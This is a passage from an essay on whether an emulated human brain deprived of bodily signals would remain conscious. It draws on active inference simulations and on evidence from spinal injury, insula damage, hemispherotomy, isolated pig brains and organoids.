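If the brain keeps trusting the signal, it can only change its expectation or tolerate the error. If each posterior becomes the next prior and the precisions stay the same, the estimate moves from 37.0 to 37.75, 37.94 and 37.98, and the emulation has in effect adopted 38 degrees as normal. If it instead holds its prior at 37.0 with a precision of 400, the estimate rises only to 37.03, but the squared-error part of the free energy is then 5.8 and stays there for as long as the reading is stuck at 38.

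In *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference* (2022), Tschantz, Barca and colleagues, including Seth, simulated three kinds of body control to explore what determines which of these outcomes occurs. The simplest corrected departures from a set point, as a reflex does. Another moved the set point in advance, based on what the agent inferred about its surroundings. The most complex added a planner that chose actions by comparing the body temperature each would produce with the preferred temperature.

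When the researchers altered the precision of bodily prediction errors, the agents became more or less sensitive to changes in their bodies and sometimes failed to correct them. When incoming signals had enough weight relative to the set point, the agents changed the set point to fit the signals and used their reflexes less. This is the first outcome in the stuck thermometer example, except that these agents' reflexes would have worked. The agents always had a simulated body that responded, so the study doesn't show what happens when bodily signals are cut off. But it gives reason to doubt that an emulation would keep its original set points if it continued to trust a signal it couldn't influence.

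The other outcome, lasting error, may be harmful. In *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, Stephan and colleagues (2016) define a failure of bodily regulation as chronically raised surprise about bodily signals. They propose that a higher layer of the brain monitors this regulation and, if the errors persist, infers that the brain can't control its body, which leads to fatigue and later depression. This is a theory about patients, and nobody has tested it on a system without a body. But if it is right, and if an emulation can feel anything, a trusted signal that never responds might make it feel exhausted. An ignored signal wouldn't, since it produces no error.

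### A simulated heart with a scrambled signal

*In the Body's Eye* (Allen, Levy, Friston and colleagues, 2022) came closer to simulating the loss of the body's signals. Its simulated subject looked at pictures of flowers or spiders while its heart moved between diastole, when the heart fills, and systole, when it contracts. The heart spent two steps in diastole for each systole when the subject was relaxed, and one when it was aroused. The subject received precise visual information only during diastole, reflecting evidence that each contraction briefly dampens the processing of outside signals. It also expected to be in systole when it saw a spider and in diastole otherwise.

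The researchers ran 60 of these subjects and, in half of them, reduced the precision of the heart signal to 0.5. With two possible states, that made the signal no better than a coin toss. All the subjects began with a calm heart and a run of flowers, then saw a spider on the fifteenth trial. In the healthy subjects, the heart sped up and the expected chance of another spider rose from about 25 per cent to almost 65 per cent. Both responses were weaker in the "lesioned" subjects, but before the spider appeared they had put the chance of one about 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the healthy subjects did.

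Both effects have the same cause. A glimpse of a spider is strong evidence during diastole and weak evidence during systole. A subject that doesn't know which state its heart is in has to treat every glimpse as somewhat unreliable, so both the spiders and the reassuring flowers change its expectations less. Losing the heart signal also made the subjects much less certain about their hearts and slightly less certain about the pictures.

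Allen and colleagues suggest that the lesion could represent a severed vagus nerve. In the terms used above, though, it was discounted noise, because the heart signal still arrived and the subject's model correctly treated it as too imprecise to be useful. The subject's heart also still sped up with arousal, so the subject had lost the sense of its heartbeat but not its control over it. An emulation with its bodily inputs cut would have lost both the sense and the control.

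The researchers built the link between heartbeat and vision into their model, which they present as a proof of principle, so it can't show how strong the effect would be in a human brain. It still shows why cutting the bodily inputs may change more than bodily feeling. An emulation would see through a camera, whose image doesn't dim when a heart contracts. But if its copied brain had learned to discount what it saw during each contraction, it might keep doing so with no heartbeat signal to time it.

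### How the stored model could change

So far the connections have stayed fixed. But an emulation that can learn will keep changing them, and the missing signals will affect what it learns.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard active inference learning rule that amounts to keeping a table of counts. The table has a row for each possible bodily reading and a column for each state the body might be in. After every reading, the agent adds to that reading's row, dividing the amount among the columns according to the probability it assigns to each state. Dividing an entry by its column's total then gives the probability of that reading in that state.

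Suppose an emulation's table has a column for "heart beating" with 90 counts for a thump and 10 for no thump, so it expects a thump 90 per cent of the time. Then its programmers cut the signal. If a missing signal doesn't count as a reading, the table never changes. If it counts as "no thump" and the emulation remains sure that its heart is beating, 900 silent moments change the counts to 90 and 910. The emulation now expects a thump only 9 per cent of the time and has unlearned what a heartbeat feels like. If it instead draws the more alarming conclusion that its heart has stopped, the silent moments go into the column for a stopped heart, and it keeps what it learned about a beating one.

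A human brain has had a lifetime of heartbeats, so its counts would be far larger than 100 and would take much longer to outweigh. The rule also doesn't include forgetting, whereas real synapses can weaken when they go unused, and a faithful emulation would copy that. The programmers could preserve the body model indefinitely by freezing every connection, but then the emulation could form no new long-term memories.

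Grimbly's team, which includes Solms, used the rule in a simulation about competing needs. Agents moved around a grid of 36 squares looking for food and water, and died if their food, water or oxygen ran out. Drinking put them under water, where their oxygen fell. Some agents got more reliable signals about whichever need seemed most urgent, at the expense of the others. Others developed a stronger preference for whatever would relieve hunger or thirst. On the eleven original layouts, unassisted agents survived for 56 per cent of an episode on average. Better signals raised this to 83 per cent, which indicates how much an agent with a body can gain from them. Stronger preferences alone raised it to 67 per cent, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

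The agents with stronger preferences stayed further from danger and passed through a narrower range of bodily states. They learned slightly more about the states they visited, but their knowledge of the others stayed almost as vague as it was at the start. An emulation would start with a detailed body model, so it would know more than these agents did. But it would pass through no bodily states, so nothing would correct the model if it drifted.

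An emulated brain might not notice that its body is missing. Whyte and colleagues describe a model by Thomas Parr and Friston of hemineglect, a condition in which brain damage leaves people unaware of one side of space. Parr and Friston represented the broken connection by making the model extremely confident in what it had already learned about that side, reasoning that new data could not change a severed link. The simulated eyes then stopped exploring the neglected side because, by the model's estimate, looking there would provide no new information. An emulation with a severed and equally confident body model might have no urge to look for its missing body.

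### Following the expected course

Whyte and colleagues use their minimal theory to make a prediction that applies directly when the body's signals are cut off. If a person's signals have no precision, both their estimates and their conscious contents should follow the course the model already expects. People can count silently, without jumping ahead, because their brains predict each number from the last with no sound to prompt them.

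So the estimate of 37.0 in the worked example could change over time. Body temperature usually dips at night and peaks late in the day, and a model that has learned this would keep predicting it, so its estimate would rise every afternoon even without a body. Expected bodily states also depend on events. Stephan and colleagues treat preparation for danger as a temporary change in the body's set points, such as a higher target for the heart rate before a confrontation. If an emulation whose bodily inputs are ignored read a threatening letter, it could predict a racing heart. In a living person the heart would confirm this prediction, but in the emulation no signal would contradict it. On the minimal theory, the emulation might still feel its heart race if the estimate met the access condition.

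That condition requires an estimate precise enough to tell the alternatives apart, and the theory allows that precision to fade. If you stare at a fixed point for long enough, objects at the edge of your vision can disappear (Troxler fading). In a model by Parr and colleagues, this happens because the brain never expects the world to stay exactly as it is. Without precise new signals, its uncertainty grows with every step until it treats the object as equally likely to be present or absent.

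The same could happen to a body model. If something in the body has two possible states, and the model gives it a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one step to the next, an emulation that was certain of the state when the signals stopped would be 90 per cent sure of it after one step, 66 per cent after five and 51 per cent after twenty. The result is different if the model makes one state more likely than the other. If a normal temperature has a 99 per cent chance of staying normal at each step, and an abnormal one has an even chance of returning to normal, the estimate settles at a 98 per cent chance that the temperature is normal.

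The prediction is therefore that an emulation would soon lose track of whether its heart was contracting or filling at a given instant, but could keep estimating indefinitely that its heart was beating at a normal rate and that it was warm enough. It is less clear what this would feel like, because people seldom notice a normal temperature. A lasting estimate that all is well might amount to a faint background feeling of being alive, or to nothing the emulation would ever notice.

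The evidence for this is indirect. Whyte and colleagues accept that experiments probably can't reduce a sense's precision to zero. Their more testable claim, that lower precision delays changes in experience, could be true even if a complete loss of precision had some further effect.

They also suggest why dreams are bizarre. In REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, high acetylcholine lets the levels of the brain's model keep exchanging messages, while signals from outside have little weight. Low noradrenaline makes the model's predictions about what comes next imprecise. They suggest that this combination makes dreams bizarre. They simulated part of this account with a listener hearing sequences of tones. Making the higher-level predictions less precise abolished the late response to a break in the overall pattern but left the early response to a single odd tone, as happens in sleeping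 people. This supports the link with noradrenaline in hearing but doesn't test the explanation of dreams.

On this account, losing bodily signals isn't enough to make experience dreamlike. An awake emulation with normal noradrenaline should still have orderly expectations about its body. However, the brainstem cells that supply noradrenaline receive input through the vagus nerve, so losing that input might lower the supply. All of the emulation's experience could then become less orderly, including what it saw and read.

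### Pressure towards a simpler model

Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, ask what happens to a system that has no input or output. They use another way of dividing up free energy:

*F* = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is how well the brain's estimates predict its signals, and complexity is how far the brain has to move from its priors to make those predictions. In the temperature example, complexity contributed 1.125 of the 1.5, and the remaining mismatch with the signal contributed 0.375. A system that loses its input has no signals to predict, so it can reduce free energy only by reducing complexity.

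One way to do so is to let each estimate return to its prior. For body temperature this gives 37.0 again, so in the short run the argument gives the same result as the zero-precision rule. A slower way is to simplify the model itself by removing parameters it doesn't need. Friston and Hobson have argued that brains do this during sleep.

Conscious brains tend to produce complex activity, meaning that recordings of it are hard to compress, and some researchers propose using this complexity as a sign of consciousness in isolated brains. If isolation pushes a system towards simplicity, it might therefore push it towards unconsciousness. Wiese and Friston reply that a good model of a complicated world has to be complicated. A sleeping brain has no current input to explain, but its model still has to fit everything the brain has experienced and will experience after waking. So the brain should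 show complex activity "even when observed in temporary isolation".

The reply assumes that the loss of signals is temporary. A sleeper needs a detailed body model again every morning, so it is worth keeping. If an emulation's bodily inputs are permanently cut, it still needs a detailed model of what it sees and reads, because those signals keep arriving, but a detailed model of digestion no longer helps it predict anything. The argument implies that, over a long enough time, the emulation would lose the detail of its body model before it lost much else. The remaining model might be quite small. It could still include a belief as simple as "My temperature is 37 degrees", since deleting that would gain little. By the same argument, a bodiless emulation, which has no sight, sound or text either, would also tend to lose detail from its model of the outside world.

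Wiese and Friston don't say how fast this would happen, and we can't infer it from their comparison with sleep, because sleepers still get signals from their hearts and lungs and reconnect with the rest of the world within hours. They use dreaming to show that a brain can go on minimising free energy while partly disconnected, so the comparison doesn't imply that experience would be dreamlike.

They do suggest that it would be evidence that an isolated system is conscious if it would minimise free energy once its isolation ended. Programmers could test an emulation this way by saving a copy every month, connecting each copy to a body and measuring how well it kept the body's temperature and blood pressure in range. The first copies should do well. If later ones did worse, the decline would show how quickly the stored model was decaying, but not what the emulation had felt in the meantime.

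## Evidence from people and brains cut off from the body

Nobody can yet test an emulated human brain without bodily inputs, so the nearest evidence comes from people who have lost some of these signals through injury or illness, and from brains or parts of brains that surgeons and scientists have isolated. If experience of any kind needs signals from the body, people who lose them should lose consciousness. If only emotion needs them, people should stay conscious but feel less emotion. But if the signals help keep the brain awake, losing them could end experience even on a theory that gives the body no special role.

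Bodily signals reach the brain through the vagus nerve, the spinal cord and the blood, and no patient has lost all three.

| Case | What the brain loses | What still arrives from a body |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck | Feeling from most of the skin and muscles, and some signals from the organs | Signals through the vagus nerve and the blood |
| Pure autonomic failure | Much of its control over the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands | Most sensation, and the blood |
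| Damage to the insula on both sides | The main cortical region for bodily signals | All three routes, as far as the brainstem |
| Dreaming | Most sight, sound and touch, and control of most muscles | Signals from the organs, and the blood |
| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Nearly all movement and much sensation | Some nerve signals, and the blood |
| Surgically disconnected hemisphere | Almost all nerve connections, including those with the brainstem | The blood |
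| Isolated pig brain | All nerve connections with the body | Only what a machine pumps through its arteries |

### Emotion after spinal cord injury

William James's theory that fear is the perception of bodily changes, such as a pounding heart and tense muscles, implies that people with a severed spinal cord should feel less of it. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with similar injuries. Most reported that their anger and fear had weakened, and the change was greatest in men whose injuries were nearest the neck. One described his remaining anger as "a mental kind of anger". But Hohmann had asked the men to compare their present feelings with those of years before. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher also questioned people with spinal injuries, and found that they still had strong emotions and often rated their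 fear as stronger than before the injury.

A later experiment by Francesca Pistoia and colleagues relied less on old memories. It found that people with a complete spinal cord injury recognised emotions in faces as well as healthy people did, but had difficulty rating their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes (described in Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*). This fits Seth's theory of emotion fairly well, since the injured people could still identify emotions but something about having them had changed.

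According to *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, a "complete" injury on the standard clinical scale means that a person has no movement or feeling below the injury. The brain still receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut through the vagus nerve, which doesn't run through the spinal cord, and it can still slow the heart through the same nerve. But injuries at or above the sixth thoracic segment, roughly level with the middle of the chest, disrupt the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves, which raise blood pressure and prepare the body for action. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* links these injuries to low blood pressure, with episodes of uncontrolled high pressure.

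People with these injuries are conscious, so feeling from below the neck isn't necessary for experience. The evidence on emotion is mixed, but it suggests that bodily signals contribute to the strength of fear and anger. People may also adapt to losing these signals. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites a 2019 study by Guadagni and colleagues in which patients relied more on reasoning, and less on simulating the emotion, to work out what someone else was feeling. An emulation that could learn might also compensate for its missing bodily signals, and its behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it had lost.

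### When the body stops responding

In pure autonomic failure, the heart responds only weakly when the brain signals it to speed up. A misfolded protein builds up in the nerves and nerve clusters that control the organs, usually from middle age onwards. Patients sweat too little and often faint because their blood pressure drops when they stand up. *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability* gives the frequency of the condition in Europe as one to nine people per million.

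This resembles one of the cases from the previous section, in which an emulation keeps sending commands and the reading never changes. The brain's sensory nerves are mostly intact, but they signal fewer changes. If emotions depended heavily on those changes, patients should feel much less emotion.

The neuroscientist Hugo Critchley and his colleagues have studied such patients since around 2000. The patients' brains responded differently to stressful tasks, but the effect on their emotional experience was subtle. In 2004 the same group tested patients on recognising emotions and judging social situations, and they did about as well as healthy people. So a racing heart seems to matter less to emotion than James thought. But the groups were small because the disease is rare. It also develops slowly, which gives the brain years to adjust, while an emulation could lose its bodily inputs suddenly.

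The result is weaker evidence against the view that experience depends on regulating a body. People with pure autonomic failure have lost much of their automatic control of the body, but they can still regulate it deliberately, by eating when hungry, putting on a coat when cold, and sitting down when faint. On Solms's account, feeling exists to guide this deliberate control.

### Losing the insula

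The insula is central to Seth's account of how the brain predicts the body. In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a patient in whom herpes simplex encephalitis, a rare brain infection, had destroyed the insula on both sides. The patient still had emotions and bodily feelings such as pain and hunger.

A second patient, known as R, had lost most of the insula on both sides, along with parts of the frontal lobes that researchers often link to the self. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), who also included Damasio and Tranel, tested several aspects of his self-awareness in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*. R recognised himself, could tell his own actions from other people's, and had a stable idea of what sort of person he was. His memory was severely damaged, which left gaps in his life story, but his self-awareness was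 otherwise largely normal.

R could also feel his heart. In 2009 Sahib Khalsa and colleagues gave him a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, and he noticed the change, as healthy volunteers did. When they numbed the skin of everyone's chest, the volunteers could still feel their hearts, but R's ability to do so declined sharply. He had apparently been relying on the thump of his heart against his chest wall, which reaches the brain through the nerves of the skin. Healthy people can feel their hearts through this route or through another that involves the insula.

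Studies of pain support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient without an insula or amygdala on either side who still found pain distressing. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had suggested that insula damage would leave people able to feel pain without minding it. A study of six stroke patients seemed to confirm this, but many of their injuries extended beyond the insula, and nobody has replicated the finding. Other researchers have found that insula damage can make people either less or more sensitive to pain. It may also make people less sensitive to others' emotions, according to *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*.

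These patients are good evidence that neither feeling nor selfhood depends on the insula, but only weak evidence that they don't depend on bodily signals, because those signals still reached the brainstem and other parts of the cortex. Damasio takes the cases to show that feeling begins in the brainstem, which is close to Solms's view. If he is right, an emulation that left out the brainstem would lose more than one that left out the insula.

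### Dreams, anaesthetics and paralysis

Most people lose contact with the world every night and still have experiences in their dreams. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes dreaming as a temporary disconnection in which changes in brain chemistry block sensory signals and prevent most movement. This blocking is easier to demonstrate for sight and sound than for signals from inside the body, and the brainstem keeps regulating the body's internal state all night.

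Anaesthetics can disconnect people more thoroughly. According to Bayne and colleagues, ketamine at some doses blocks signals from both outside and inside the body, so surgeons can operate while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Other drugs can have a similar effect. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* reports two experiments on healthy men, one with 39 volunteers given propofol or dexmedetomidine and another with 37 in non-REM sleep. The researchers woke the men from an unresponsive state and interviewed them straight away. Most reported experiences, many of which included nothing from their surroundings.

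*Nothingness Is All There Is* collects accounts of being aware during sleep without being aware of any object. Eight of twelve participants reported knowing that they were aware, and two knew in the background that they were in bed or asleep. If these memories are accurate, an experience can have very little bodily content. They don't show that an experience can occur without bodily signals, because those signals could support it without being part of its content.

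Guillain-Barré syndrome comes closer to cutting off the signals themselves. The immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and in the worst cases the patient can't move, breathe or blink. Bayne and colleagues note that this can look like brain death, although the brain's electrical activity is normal or only slightly slow. The sensory nerves are severely but not completely blocked. Some patients who recover remember being vividly conscious while fully paralysed.

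These patients often have strange experiences. *Neuropsychiatric manifestations in inflammatory neuropathies* summarises a 1983 study in which six of eight patients remembered visual hallucinations, which they usually described as frightening, though the researchers used no formal tests. In a larger 2005 study by Valérie Cochen and colleagues, almost a third of critically ill patients had mental changes, about twice the rate among other intensive-care patients. According to *Patients' Dreams and Unreal Experiences During Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Hospitalization*, the researchers separated vivid dreams during sleep from illusions, which distort something real, and hallucinations, which have no outside cause. Some patients felt that their bodies were tilting.

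Predictive processing offers a natural explanation. The patient's brain gets few reliable signals to correct its predictions, so its model of the body could easily go wrong about which way up the body is. Consistent with this, *Altered mental status in "Guillain-Barré syndrome"* reports that the changes were more common in patients whose disease had also disrupted the automatic control of their organs.

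But there are other explanations. Those patients may have been sicker. López-Hernández, Briseño-Godinez and colleagues (2021), in *Inpatient Delirium in Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, give the rate of delirium among hospital patients in general as 14 to 56 per cent, and mention that the immune reaction may affect the brain directly. Broken sleep probably contributes too. Cochen's comparison with other intensive-care patients shows that ordinary delirium is not the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out the immune reaction or broken sleep.

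Even so, these patients show that a person can remain conscious for days with little sensation and no movement. They also cast some doubt on the prediction that an emulation's experience would follow an orderly, expected course once its signals stopped, because severe disconnection often produces fear and confusion, at least in people.

### Islands of awareness

All these people could eventually report what had happened to them, because the disconnection was partial or temporary. Bayne and colleagues asked whether consciousness could survive where no report would ever be possible. They define an island of awareness as a conscious stream or system whose contents aren't shaped by sensory input from the world or the body, and which can't be expressed through movement.

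A bodiless emulation, if conscious, would be an island of awareness. An emulation that lost only its bodily inputs would not be, because it could still see, hear or read, and could answer questions, so islands are the more extreme test. If a living island exists, experience doesn't require a current connection to a body or the world. If none exists, the reason might be the missing body, the missing world, or damage done in cutting the tissue off.

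Theories of consciousness differ on whether islands are possible. Externalists think the physical basis of consciousness extends beyond the brain into the body and surroundings, so they are unlikely to accept that islands could exist. On most theories, that basis is entirely in the brain, and the body only affects what happens there. These theories allow islands in principle but differ on the kind of brain activity an island would need. Wiese and Friston contribute to this debate with an analysis of isolated systems.

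Some evidence supports the internalist side. Bayne and colleagues point out that surgeons can produce experiences, including feelings that seem to come from inside the body, by stimulating the cortex directly. People who go blind can still imagine, dream and hallucinate sights. In both cases, the brain produces a particular experience without the signal that would normally cause it. But the rest of the brain stays connected to a body throughout, so these examples can't establish that a whole conscious mind could be cut off in the same way.

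### The disconnected hemisphere

Some children with epilepsy that drugs can't control have a hemispherotomy, in which surgeons cut the connections between the damaged part of the cortex, often an entire hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, including the thalamus and brainstem. The surgeons leave the isolated tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The children remain conscious because one hemisphere is enough for that, but the isolated side cannot report whether it is conscious too.

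Brain scans at first suggested that a surgically isolated hemisphere might be conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two children and found organised networks in the isolated hemisphere. A computer program trained on data from patients with brain injuries classed the pattern as closest to a minimally conscious state.

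Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, compared 26 people who had had the operation with 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a group of regions that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or plan. In 18 patients, the original damage overlapped too much with the network for the researchers to analyse the isolated side. In the other eight, activity in the network's regions on that side still rose and fell together, much as it does in a healthy brain.

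Activity in some other brain regions normally falls when activity in the default-mode network rises, but this opposition was weaker on the isolated side. People with reduced consciousness show similar losses. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so they don't conclude that the isolated hemisphere is aware. They also caution that signals from the healthy side may have leaked into the measurements near the middle of the brain.

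Electrical recordings suggest the opposite. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Seth, Bayne and Marcello Massimini, studied ten children, seven with a whole hemisphere disconnected and three with a large part of one. They used scalp recordings made while the children lay awake, up to a year before surgery and 6 to 36 months after it. They discarded stretches with epileptic activity, leaving at least three minutes of each recording.

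Slow waves of less than two cycles per second became stronger on the isolated side in all ten children. During a slow wave, neurons across an area of cortex alternate between firing and silence, and the silences interrupt the prolonged exchanges of signals that many researchers think consciousness requires.

The team also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength, or power, of the activity falls as its frequency rises. An exponent of −2 means that power drops to a quarter each time the frequency doubles, and −3 means that it drops to an eighth. A more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates, as in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state. The team compared the children's exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen into deep sleep during a daytime nap. The connected hemisphere's exponent matched the healthy children's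 waking values, while the isolated hemisphere's fell between their values for the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest.

Activity on the isolated side differed from ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it lacked spindles, the brief bursts of faster activity that the thalamus normally generates during sleep. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Massimini calls the slow waves a "default state" that the cortex enters whenever something disconnects it.

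Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated hemisphere is probably absent or reduced, which seems the fairest reading. The surviving networks are weak evidence of awareness, because similar networks persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and even in some comas. But slow waves do not prove unconsciousness, since they are also prominent in people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, who are awake and conscious. When researchers wake people from the deepest stage of sleep, about 70 per cent report no experience, and a sizeable minority report some. Activity in the diseased hemisphere was already somewhat slower than in the healthy one before surgery, and nineteen scalp electrodes could miss a small patch of cortex that was still active.

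The isolated hemisphere had exchanged signals with a body for years, and its connections presumably retained much of what it had learned about the body, but this didn't keep it awake. That counts against the idea that a stored body model will continue running by itself in any piece of cortex that contains it.

It is much weaker evidence on whether bodily signals are necessary, because the surgery disconnects the cortex from the brainstem and thalamus as well as from the body. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves to the loss of these deep connections. The healthy hemisphere also lost its links with the opposite side, but it kept its deep connections and stayed awake. An emulation of the cortex alone would therefore probably produce slow waves too, which would be a sign that the copy was accurate.

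### What would keep an emulation awake?

A whole-brain emulation would include the deep structures, so the next problem is whether these would keep working without a body. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles they might have. The brainstem might only cause consciousness, as lightning can start a forest fire. Something else could then take its place, just as a cigarette could start the same fire, and engineers might wake an isolated cortex with chemicals or electrical pulses. Alternatively, activity in the deep structures might be part of consciousness itself. Solms and Friston hold a view of this kind, since they identify feeling with the process that arouses the cortex.

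An emulation that includes the brainstem would satisfy either account if its brainstem stayed active. Experiments on cats give some reason to expect that it would. In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through cats' midbrains, and the cortex in front of the cut stayed in a sleep-like state with slow waves. In the late 1950s Cesira Batini, Giuseppe Moruzzi and colleagues in Pisa cut slightly further back, through the middle of the pons. The brain in front of this cut still received signals from the eyes and nose, but not from the vagus nerve, the spinal cord or the nerves of the face, which enter behind it. The cats' cortex showed a waking pattern most of the time, more than in intact cats, and their eyes followed objects that moved up and down.

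Among living animals, these cats are the closest match for an emulation whose bodily inputs have been cut. They kept two senses but lost every nerve from the body, and the tissue between the two cuts was enough to keep the cortex awake. The result also makes it less likely that losing the vagus nerve would by itself leave the cortex short of noradrenaline. It doesn't settle whether the cats felt anything. Their brains were also not fully cut off from the body, because blood from a living body still carried warmth, salt and hormones to the hypothalamus.

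A programmer would have to supply those values. The brain also tracks how long it has been awake, partly through adenosine, a chemical that builds up as neurons use energy and makes people sleepy. An emulation that included adenosine but had no way of clearing it might drift into slow waves after a day or so, and one without adenosine might never sleep normally. Whether an emulation stays awake could thus depend on decisions about chemistry that have little to do with whether it has a body model. Anyone who saw an emulation fall into slow waves would need to rule out this kind of error before concluding that minds need bodies.

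### Brains kept alive outside the body

Scientists can also remove the body entirely. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (2019), Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues took the brains of pigs that had died in slaughterhouses four hours earlier. They connected the arteries to a machine that pumped in an oxygen-carrying fluid at body temperature for six hours. The small blood vessels reopened, the cells used sugar and oxygen again, and far fewer neurons died than in untreated brains. The researchers also found some spontaneous activity at synapses, but according to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, the evidence for it came from a small number of neurons examined outside the brain.

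The brains never regained the coordinated electrical activity that surface recordings detect in living brains. This is not evidence that an isolated brain must be unconscious, because the researchers' fluid contained a substance that suppresses neural activity. The four hours without oxygen may also have done too much damage. The surgeons separated the brains above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, so they also lacked the nucleus where most vagus signals arrive.

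A later experiment produced more activity. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) reconnected pig brains to circulating blood after about ten minutes without it. Within half an hour, all five brains showed alpha or beta waves, the faster rhythms typical of an awake brain. In four of the five, the waves vanished after three to five hours. When the team added a living pig's liver to the circuit, the waves lasted the full six hours in all five brains.

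After brains in a circuit with a liver had gone 50 minutes without blood, their electrical waves returned and lasted. After 60 minutes without blood, the waves returned for a few hours and then disappeared. After four hours, they did not return, which suggests that damage alone could explain why the brains in Vrselja's study showed none.

Guo and colleagues treat alpha and beta waves as signs of conscious activity. That reads too much into them, since some people in a coma have alpha waves too. But the experiment is evidence against the claim that a brain needs signals from its own body to show fast, waking-type rhythms. The liver helped by keeping the tissue healthy, probably in part by making an alternative fuel for the neurons. For a biological naturalist like Seth, this kind of support may be close to what matters most for consciousness. For a functionalist, an emulation doesn't need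 it, because simulated neurons run out of fuel only if someone programs them to.

Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale research, now connects donated human brains to similar machines. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, reports that there is little coordinated firing and that the company keeps the brains under anaesthetic to reduce it further. This precaution against waking the brains is sensible, but it means they won't show whether a human brain could be conscious without a body.

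### Brains that never had a body

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They have never sensed anything, so they could reveal whether consciousness needs contact with a body and a world, either now or in the past. Some produce waves that resemble the brain activity of premature babies. Researchers have been growing larger organoids and keeping them alive longer. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, describes some that scientists kept in a laboratory for five years.

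Nobody has shown that an organoid is conscious, and a negative result would be hard to interpret because most organoids are tiny and lack much of a brain's structure. A conscious organoid would be strong evidence that neither a body nor a past with one is necessary. Seth would draw a separate lesson from it, since organoids are alive. *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before* (Cara, 2026) reports that a team led from Stanford transplanted organoids into mice, where they formed working networks. The transplanted tissue has a blood supply and a living host, so studying it no longer tests what a brain can do alone.

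An emulation's connections, unlike an organoid's, would have been shaped by decades of heartbeats and meals, though the emulation itself would never have had a heartbeat or eaten a meal. If only the effects of that history on the brain matter, the emulation has them, but if the system itself must have lived through it, the emulation has no more bodily history than an organoid.

### A living body in the background

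Those who think consciousness requires a body can reply that none of these human cases is a mind with no body to regulate. The patients with spinal injuries had working vagus nerves, the patients without an insula had working brainstems, and the paralysed patients had beating hearts that supplied their brains with blood. Even the isolated hemisphere got warm, oxygenated blood from a body that the other half of the brain helped to keep alive.

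A critic can answer that experience doesn't seem to fade in proportion to the bodily signals people lose. Someone with a severed spinal cord has lost a large share of these signals and is as conscious as anyone else, though their anger may be somewhat milder. If bodily signals were the basis of experience, losing so many should have changed experience more.

I find this answer only partly convincing. R. felt his heartbeat normally after losing one route for it, and the loss became obvious only when Khalsa's team numbed another. Because the remaining routes can compensate, partial losses can show that a particular route isn't necessary, but not what would happen if all of them were lost. The cats with a cut through the pons come closest to testing that, but blood still carried signals from their bodies to their brains.

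The comparison can also lead us to underestimate how well an emulation would do. Patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome are very ill, children who have a hemispherotomy have had severe epilepsy, and the pig brains had been without oxygen. An emulation could lose its bodily signals without any of this damage.

### How to look for an island

Behaviour can't reveal an island of awareness, so Bayne and colleagues suggest testing the brain's internal responses. The best-known method is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record how the activity spreads. In an unconscious brain, the response usually stays local or spreads in a simple, repetitive pattern, whereas in a conscious brain it spreads widely and differs from place to place, which makes it harder to compress. The index has detected consciousness in people who were dreaming or under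 ketamine and could report it only later.

Nobody has yet published results from this test on an isolated hemisphere. Both Colombo's and Bauer's teams recommend it, although a magnetic pulse could set off a seizure in tissue prone to epilepsy. A simpler test is possible in some patients, because the surgery sometimes leaves the nerves for smell connected to the isolated side. If that side responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours, it would be doing more than producing slow waves.

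Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, question whether complexity measures can establish awareness in such cases. Researchers have validated these measures in people and animals by checking them against other signs of consciousness, which an island lacks. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge the problem, especially for organoids, whose consciousness, if any, might involve unfamiliar patterns of activity. They think confidence should grow if several measures agree and a good theory explains why.

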